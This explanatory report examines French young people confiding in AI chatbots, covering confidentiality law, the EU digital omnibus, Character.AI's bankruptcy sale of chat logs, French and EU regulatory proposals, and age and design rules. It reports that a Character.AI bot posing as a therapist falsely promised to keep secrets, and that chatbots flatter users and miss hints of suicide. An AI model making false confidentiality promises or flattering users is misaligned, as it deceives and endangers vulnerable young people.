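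Professional secrecy doesn't cover what people tell a chatbot. A French doctor who reveals what a patient has said risks a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, with exceptions for cases such as child abuse. This duty comes with the profession, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot or the company that runs it. The company must still keep personal data secure, as an online shop must. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal confidentiality of those with a therapist and that a court could require the company to produce them.

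A chatbot can claim to keep secrets, so a user might easily believe that it does. Jones (2026) describes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* how two American consumer organisations tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company never made that promise, and the language model produced the sentence because it is what a therapist would say.

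### The proposal on AI training

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital law called the digital omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Bada (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI* that this position includes a new GDPR article that would allow companies to develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest.

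For ordinary personal data, this would mostly confirm what companies already do. Meta has trained its models on adult Europeans' public posts on this basis since May 2025, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it. According to Bada, Google and OpenAI read the law the same way. The Council's text does keep a limit, in a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) stating that developing AI is not a legitimate interest in itself and that each case needs its own assessment.

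The changes to people's rights matter more for young users. The Commission wanted to let anyone withdraw their data from training without giving a reason. The Council removed this right and kept only the GDPR's existing right to object, which a company can override if it has "compelling legitimate grounds". It also moved the special protection of children from the article to a recital, which can guide judges but doesn't bind companies in the same way.

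The Council would allow health and other sensitive data in training material as long as their presence is "incidental and residual". A company that finds such data would have to delete them, unless this is technically impossible or takes a clearly disproportionate effort. It would then only have to contain the data by technical means.

It isn't clear how this would apply to Manon. A company could call her message residual because it would be a tiny part of any training set. But the message is about her panic attacks, and when about half of young people in France ask AI for advice on personal problems, health information in a chatbot's records is hardly incidental. If the wording is kept, a court will probably have to decide.

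The privacy association noyb called the plan "digital expropriation", and Europe's data protection authorities had jointly raised concerns in February. The people concerned could still object and make the company justify itself, so Bada overstates slightly in writing that they would have no say. However, a 15-year-old is unlikely to win a dispute with Google over whether its grounds are compelling. The plan had not become law by late October. The European Parliament had not settled its position, and the negotiations between the institutions had no timetable.

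### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A privacy policy is a promise from a company, and companies can fail. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and its most valuable assets included records of what people had told its chatbot characters.

Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, notified the court of their concerns. They called for "protections for children and consumers in any sale" (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026) and set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. The company's lawyers then drew up a standard contract for bidders. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract included none of the nine conditions.

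On 14 November, the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. According to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), the contract required a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without asking for their consent again, and the privacy promises were to end once the sale closed.

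The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale on 23 November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises their filing. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. Some users had written about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, sometimes to characters that posed as therapists or physicians. The company had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, which can reveal a user's rough location, and had given flagged users risk scores.

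The total appears to come from the company itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces a figure of 21.6 million accounts to company records quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky. That figure counts accounts, and some people will have opened more than one. The number of minors, however, is probably too low, because children who gave a false age count as adults.

The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could sell the data again. Character.AI had told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general also pointed out that bankruptcy doesn't suspend other laws, such as the federal ban on sharing information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

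Under American bankruptcy law, a court can approve a sale of personal information that would break the seller's own privacy policy only after appointing an independent privacy expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, and considering whether the sale would violate other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general announced on 30 November that the bankruptcy court had ordered such a review. The judge had also made the company name the investor behind Smirks and Pangs, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

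Smirks and Pangs won the auction, but at a much higher price and on somewhat different terms. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, puts the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the whole platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories, but that no under-18s' accounts or associated data would go to the new owner.

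That is a real concession if the court makes it binding. It answers the most serious objection, and the announced terms no longer match the common late-November headlines that described the deal as a sale of children's chats. But the data of a 14-year-old who registered as 19 would presumably be transferred with the adults', and so might that of someone who wrote to a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18. The company did not say whether it would delete the minors' data excluded from the sale. The announced terms also do not remove anything the AI models may have learned from children's conversations. Jones had asked the court to delay the sale of the models until someone had established how the company built them.

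The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them at the end of the month.

The accounts in the dispute are American. European users could also invoke the GDPR, which still applies after a sale, although enforcing it against a new owner in the United States may be slow. General-purpose chatbots carry a similar risk, since OpenAI's privacy policy also allows it to pass on personal data in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. OpenAI is not about to close, but Manon is 15, and the record of her panic attacks could outlast the company's current owners or privacy policy.

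### What not to confide

CNIL advises people not to give chatbots personal or confidential information. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what the survey counted as personal use, so the advice is more practical as a rule about details. Manon can describe the panic attacks and leave out her surname, her school, her teacher's name and her town, none of which would improve the answer. She should be even more careful with other people's secrets, since a friend whose self-harm she describes hasn't agreed to have it shared.

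It is best not to share passwords, identity documents, medical reports or intimate photos with a chatbot. A medical report usually has the patient's name, date of birth and doctor at the top, so typing out only the sentence that needs explaining is safer than uploading the page.

Leaving out names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because an email address and often a phone number are still linked to the account. A temporary conversation is better for a sensitive subject, and it is better to switch off training before the conversation than after it. CNIL has published instructions for objecting to the main chatbots' use of conversations for training. It is also worth checking saved memories from time to time and deleting any that a family member shouldn't see.

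## What have authorities done since, and what do they propose?

So far the survey has contributed to recommendations but not to any law. A Council of Europe committee discussed the survey in June 2026, and a French expert commission proposed in November that companies be required to assess consumer chatbots before putting them on the market. The EU rules already in force require much less of companies, and the protections that companies have introduced for minors work only if the companies can tell which users are minors.

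### The Council of Europe session and the sponsors' booklet

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, held a session on 5 June 2026, a month after the survey came out. Its committee for human rights in biomedicine and health invited experts, policymakers and representatives of young people. In its account of the session, the Council cites the survey for the claim that over 90% of young people in several European countries use conversational AI, "increasingly" for advice on personal and health issues. In the survey, use is above 90% only in Germany and about 88% across all four countries. A single survey also can't show an increase.

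The speakers distinguished between general-purpose chatbots that people use informally for their health, companion chatbots, and specialised health and well-being apps. They said that several sets of rules may apply to a chatbot but that none covers it adequately. EU medical device law, for example, applies to software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating depression. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT for that purpose, so the law doesn't treat it as a medical device, even if a 16-year-old talks to it every night about her depression.

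Representatives of some specialised apps said their products enter the market without prior assessment or clear liability rules. This is credible because companies rarely volunteer unflattering information about their products, though an established company may also welcome rules that would keep out new competitors.

Speakers asked for clearer labelling, regulation that keeps pace with the products, and an ethical framework for chatbots that young people use or are likely to use. The words "likely to use" would extend the framework to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design for children.

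CNIL and Groupe VYV published their booklet, *La Voix des jeunesses* ("The voice of young people"), on 18 November. It combines the survey with personal accounts and expert opinion. CNIL presents it as a way to understand how intimate conversations with AI may affect young people's mental health and what personal information they choose to share. The booklet can help parents and teachers start a conversation, but it imposes no obligations on OpenAI or Google.

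In the same month, the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution setting out eleven principles for AI in education. CNIL chairs the working group on digital education, according to its *IA et éducation*. Because the resolution concerns the education sector, it is more relevant to a chatbot that a school provides than to one that a pupil uses privately.

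### What the French commission recommends

The most ambitious proposals come from a commission on "generative AI and vulnerabilities". Generative AI means programs that produce text, images or sound, including chatbots. On 20 February 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, asked an advisory council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), to set up the commission, with particular attention to protecting minors online. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the final report was due in September. President Emmanuel Macron received it on 10 November.

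The expert commission on generative AI and vulnerabilities titled its report *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without preventing"). Its nine independent experts held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations, according to a statement from the French president's office (Élysée, *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »*, 2026). An AI researcher, Serena Villata, and two psychiatrists, Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina, led the work.

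The commission almost certainly used the CNIL and Groupe VYV survey. According to *Enfants et IA* (2026), an article in Le Courrier de France, a newspaper produced entirely by AI, the report states that nearly one in two young people in France talks to generative AI about personal subjects. That matches the survey's 48% and correctly limits the figure to France, which Reuters had not done.

According to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) and Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, the recommendations include the following:

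- Strict limits, from the design stage, on flattery and on features that make a chatbot seem too human, so that companies can't exploit psychological weaknesses for profit
- An assessment of each consumer system by experts from several fields before it goes on the market, and further assessment as a condition for staying there, as with medicines
- Access for authorities and approved researchers to data on how companies train the models, how people use them and how they make money
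- Specific protections for minors
- Large-scale teaching about AI from an early age

The first of these rests on a theory of how attachment arises. CIANum describes attachment to a chatbot as a one-sided projection, since the program feels nothing in return. In its view, flattery and human-like behaviour keep people talking, and design choices add to the risks for mental health. In a video that accompanies Colombain (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle générative*, Villata similarly argues that AI companions always agree with their users and that the real problem is emotional dependence.

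It isn't clear how far the commission wants to go. Xinhua describes limits on *excessive* flattery and human-likeness, while *IA : tous vulnérables*, an article from CNRS, the French research organisation that employs Villata, summarises the report as a call to remove *any* emotional bias from these systems. A chatbot could still tell a pupil that failing an exam must be upsetting under the milder version, but perhaps not under the stricter one.

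Some of the figures the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique published with its report, *Protéger sans empêcher*, are weaker than they look. The council's web page on the report says that 92% of adolescents admit spending more time than they would like on these tools. Le Courrier de France traces this to a survey of 764 young users, which counted anyone who said so about at least one of four types of tool. For ChatGPT and similar chatbots, the figure was 45%. The report also says that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI, but this is based on about eleven of the 107 young people questioned by an association. Even if those 107 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 5% and 16%.

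These weaknesses matter more for any claim about how many teenagers need protection than for the recommendations on flattery, which have some support from experiments with adults.

France would also probably have to persuade the rest of the EU before it could require ChatGPT to pass an exam to stay in the country, a possibility raised in the headline of Le Fil IA's summary. The EU's AI Act prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI systems unless the Act allows them.

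### The charter for children

The day before he received the report, Macron said that AI companies would accept the principle of a prior audit and "pre-certification" of models before children could use them. He also told the newspaper *Les Échos* that certain uses of AI should be banned if they put children at risk (Loupia, *Chatbots, jouets connectés*, 2026; Euronews, *Macron veut interdire l’IA lorsqu’elle menace la santé mentale des enfants*, 2026).

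The Élysée then published its *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* on 10 November 2026. According to Le Courrier de France, it doesn't contain the word "certification". Under the charter, companies test their own products before release, "where relevant", so a company could skip a test it judged irrelevant without breaking the charter.

The charter includes a joint commitment to independent research, with annexes on how to organise the programme, evaluate products and publish the results. This could be more useful than the promise of tests, because researchers still have hardly any evidence on how general-purpose chatbots affect teenagers, and the companies hold most of the data needed to study it.

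Governments have also made general promises to each other. At their June summit in Evian, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large economies, called for stronger digital safeguards for under-18s (ICTjournal's *Des garde-fous pour les mineurs, un cap pour l’IA* (2026)). At the Paris Peace Forum in November, dozens of countries signed a declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

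### What the law already requires

Two parts of the AI Act are directly relevant to minors who confide in chatbots. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is narrow. To apply it to a chatbot that flatters a 14-year-old, an authority would have to show that the chatbot exploits a weakness due to her age, that this materially distorts her behaviour, and that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The authority would not have to show that the company intended to distort her behaviour. But the harm is hard to prove. In trials with adults, chatbots that agreed with their users had only small average effects. The ban is more likely to apply to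 a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt herself than to one that always takes her side against her friends.

The second rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know by the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule changes nothing for Manon, the invented 15-year-old who told ChatGPT about her panic attacks, because she already knows that ChatGPT is an AI system. It matters more for companion chatbots that play human characters. But a user who knows she is talking to a machine can still believe it when it claims to be a therapist and promises confidentiality.

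Neither rule sets a minimum age. In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. In France, Miller (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, presented a bill to keep under-15s off social networks and limit the hours of use for those aged 15 to 18. The bill's title and first article concern social networks, so it would not have stopped a 12-year-old from confiding in ChatGPT.

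According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, CIANum concluded in a March 2026 note on age checks that reform could be considered only at European level. CIANum suggested considering it in the 2027 revision of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. A binding minimum age for chatbots across Europe is therefore unlikely to take effect soon.

### What the companies have introduced

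Companies have moved faster than legislators, partly because bereaved families sued them. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. Each of these protections has a weak point.

OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from signals such as how old the account is, when the user is active and what age they have stated. If it classifies someone as a minor, ChatGPT switches to a version with less sexual, violent and romantic content. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

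For example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 200 of them minors, and its software recognises 90% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. The software would give the protected version to 180 minors and miss 20. It would also give that version to 40 adults, who would have to hand over a photo or use a chatbot meant for teenagers. Stricter settings would miss fewer minors but inconvenience more adults.

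ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, switch off its memory, and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. But both have to agree to the link, and Manon, whose mother doesn't know about the panic attacks, has good reason to refuse. In the survey, only 36% of anxious French respondents found it easy to talk to their parents about their problems, so the young people whom an alert might help most are probably among the least likely to agree to the link.

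*Crisis referral.* When a general-purpose chatbot recognises that someone may be suicidal, it typically suggests a helpline. In France this is 3114, which is free and open day and night. But in simulations by Mock and colleagues, chatbots often failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk. According to Le Courrier de France, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections could weaken during long conversations. This is a risk for teenagers in distress, who may well talk for hours.

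### Restricting access by age

The table shows estimates, based on the survey, of how many people different age limits would affect. The estimates again assume equal numbers of young people in France at each age from 11 to 25.

| Minimum age | Where the limit comes from | Personal users below it (%) | People with a suspected anxiety disorder below it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | OpenAI's terms of use | 10 | 6 |
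| 15 | French bill on social networks | 21 | 13 |
| 16 | European Parliament's resolution, for AI companions | 26 | 17 |
| 18 | Character.AI, for open-ended conversations | 39 | 28 |

Even a ban on all chatbots for under-18s would miss about three in five personal users aged 11 to 25, and more than 70% of those with a suspected anxiety disorder. Minors' true shares may be somewhat higher if younger respondents disclosed less. But an age limit would probably do little to address concerns about anxious young people who confide in AI.

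Age limits are also hard to enforce. OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13, but 66% of 11- and 12-year-olds in France use AI tools. Some of these children may use other products or an account that a parent set up.

The case for a limit is stronger for the youngest. Most of them find it easy to talk to their parents and friends, so they would lose little if they could no longer ask a chatbot.

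This argument doesn't help a child who has nobody else to tell. A 12-year-old who is afraid of her father may dare to tell only a chatbot, and a ban would take that away. Supporters of a limit can answer that a chatbot protects such a child poorly, because it may miss her hints and can't come to her aid. They can also point out that she could still use ChatGPT if the limit covered only companion chatbots. Such a limit seems a sensible compromise, though it's unclear from the survey how many children it would affect.

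### Changing how chatbots are designed

A design rule protects a 23-year-old as well as a 13-year-old, and nobody has to prove their age. This is its main advantage, because personal use in France is highest among 23- to 25-year-olds. It also fits the commission's principle that the burden of protection should not fall on users or those around them.

The survey gives some support for rules against false authority. Among French personal users, 30% agree that AI is never wrong. A chatbot that flagged uncertain answers more often, or prompted users to consider what the other person in a quarrel might say, could correct this belief. The survey gives less support for removing all warmth. Few French respondents totally regard AI as a friend, but more than a third of personal users turn to it to feel listened to without judgement. If their chatbot became cold, some of them would lose a harmless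 comfort, and others would move to a companion chatbot from a company that ignores the rules.

Regulators could draw the line elsewhere, because a chatbot can be patient without flattering its users. It can listen to a boy at two in the morning without telling him that his friend is entirely to blame. California has taken a practical approach. Since January 2026, its law on companion chatbots has required operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. An inspector can check whether a reminder appears much more easily than whether a chatbot is "excessively" human.

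Design rules can probably stop a chatbot from playing a 15-year-old's boyfriend, but they can't make it notice what a user only hints at. In Mock and colleagues' simulations, the safety instruction greatly reduced failures on emotional dependence but didn't help chatbots respond to hints of suicide.

An assessment before release could help here, because it would test what a chatbot does and not only what its maker told it to do. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a medicine keeps the same composition for years, whereas companies replace their chatbots every few months. A trial with real teenagers could easily take longer than the product stays on sale. Tests with simulated users are quick enough to repeat for each version, and trials could then follow for the products that most young people use.

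### Teaching users and expanding human care

In the survey, 85% of young people in France said they would like more information. Lessons could cover what not to tell a chatbot, how to opt out of having conversations used to train AI, and why chatbots tend to agree with their users. These lessons need no new European law and could start next term.

Information alone probably wouldn't change much. French personal users are more likely than other respondents to feel well informed about the risks of AI, so feeling informed doesn't stop people from confiding. They may have learned about the risks by using chatbots, or they may overrate what they know. Companies and governments might also use lessons as an excuse. If a 13-year-old has had an hour on AI at school, they can more easily blame her when a chatbot gives her dangerous advice.

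But teaching can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot. In ten minutes, a teacher can show pupils ChatGPT agreeing with both sides of the same quarrel, and they will probably take its advice less literally afterwards.

Some French personal users turn to AI because a psychologist costs too much or because they don't dare see one, and both reasons are more common among anxious users. France's *Mon soutien psy* scheme reduces the cost by covering up to twelve sessions a year with participating psychologists, at €50 each. Public health insurance pays 60%, and complementary insurers such as mutuals normally pay the rest. Some of those who mentioned cost may not know about the scheme, or may have found no participating psychologist nearby. A chatbot that recommended the scheme by name would be more useful to them than one that only advised them to see a professional.

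More psychologists wouldn't replace chatbots for most personal users. About half of personal users value AI's constant availability, and no clinic can offer every teenager an appointment at midnight. Many of teenagers' questions, such as how to apologise to a sister, don't call for an appointment. More care would mainly help the minority who want a psychologist and can't reach one. Judging by the reasons personal users gave, this group is at most about one in six young people in France, but it probably includes many of those who are worst off.
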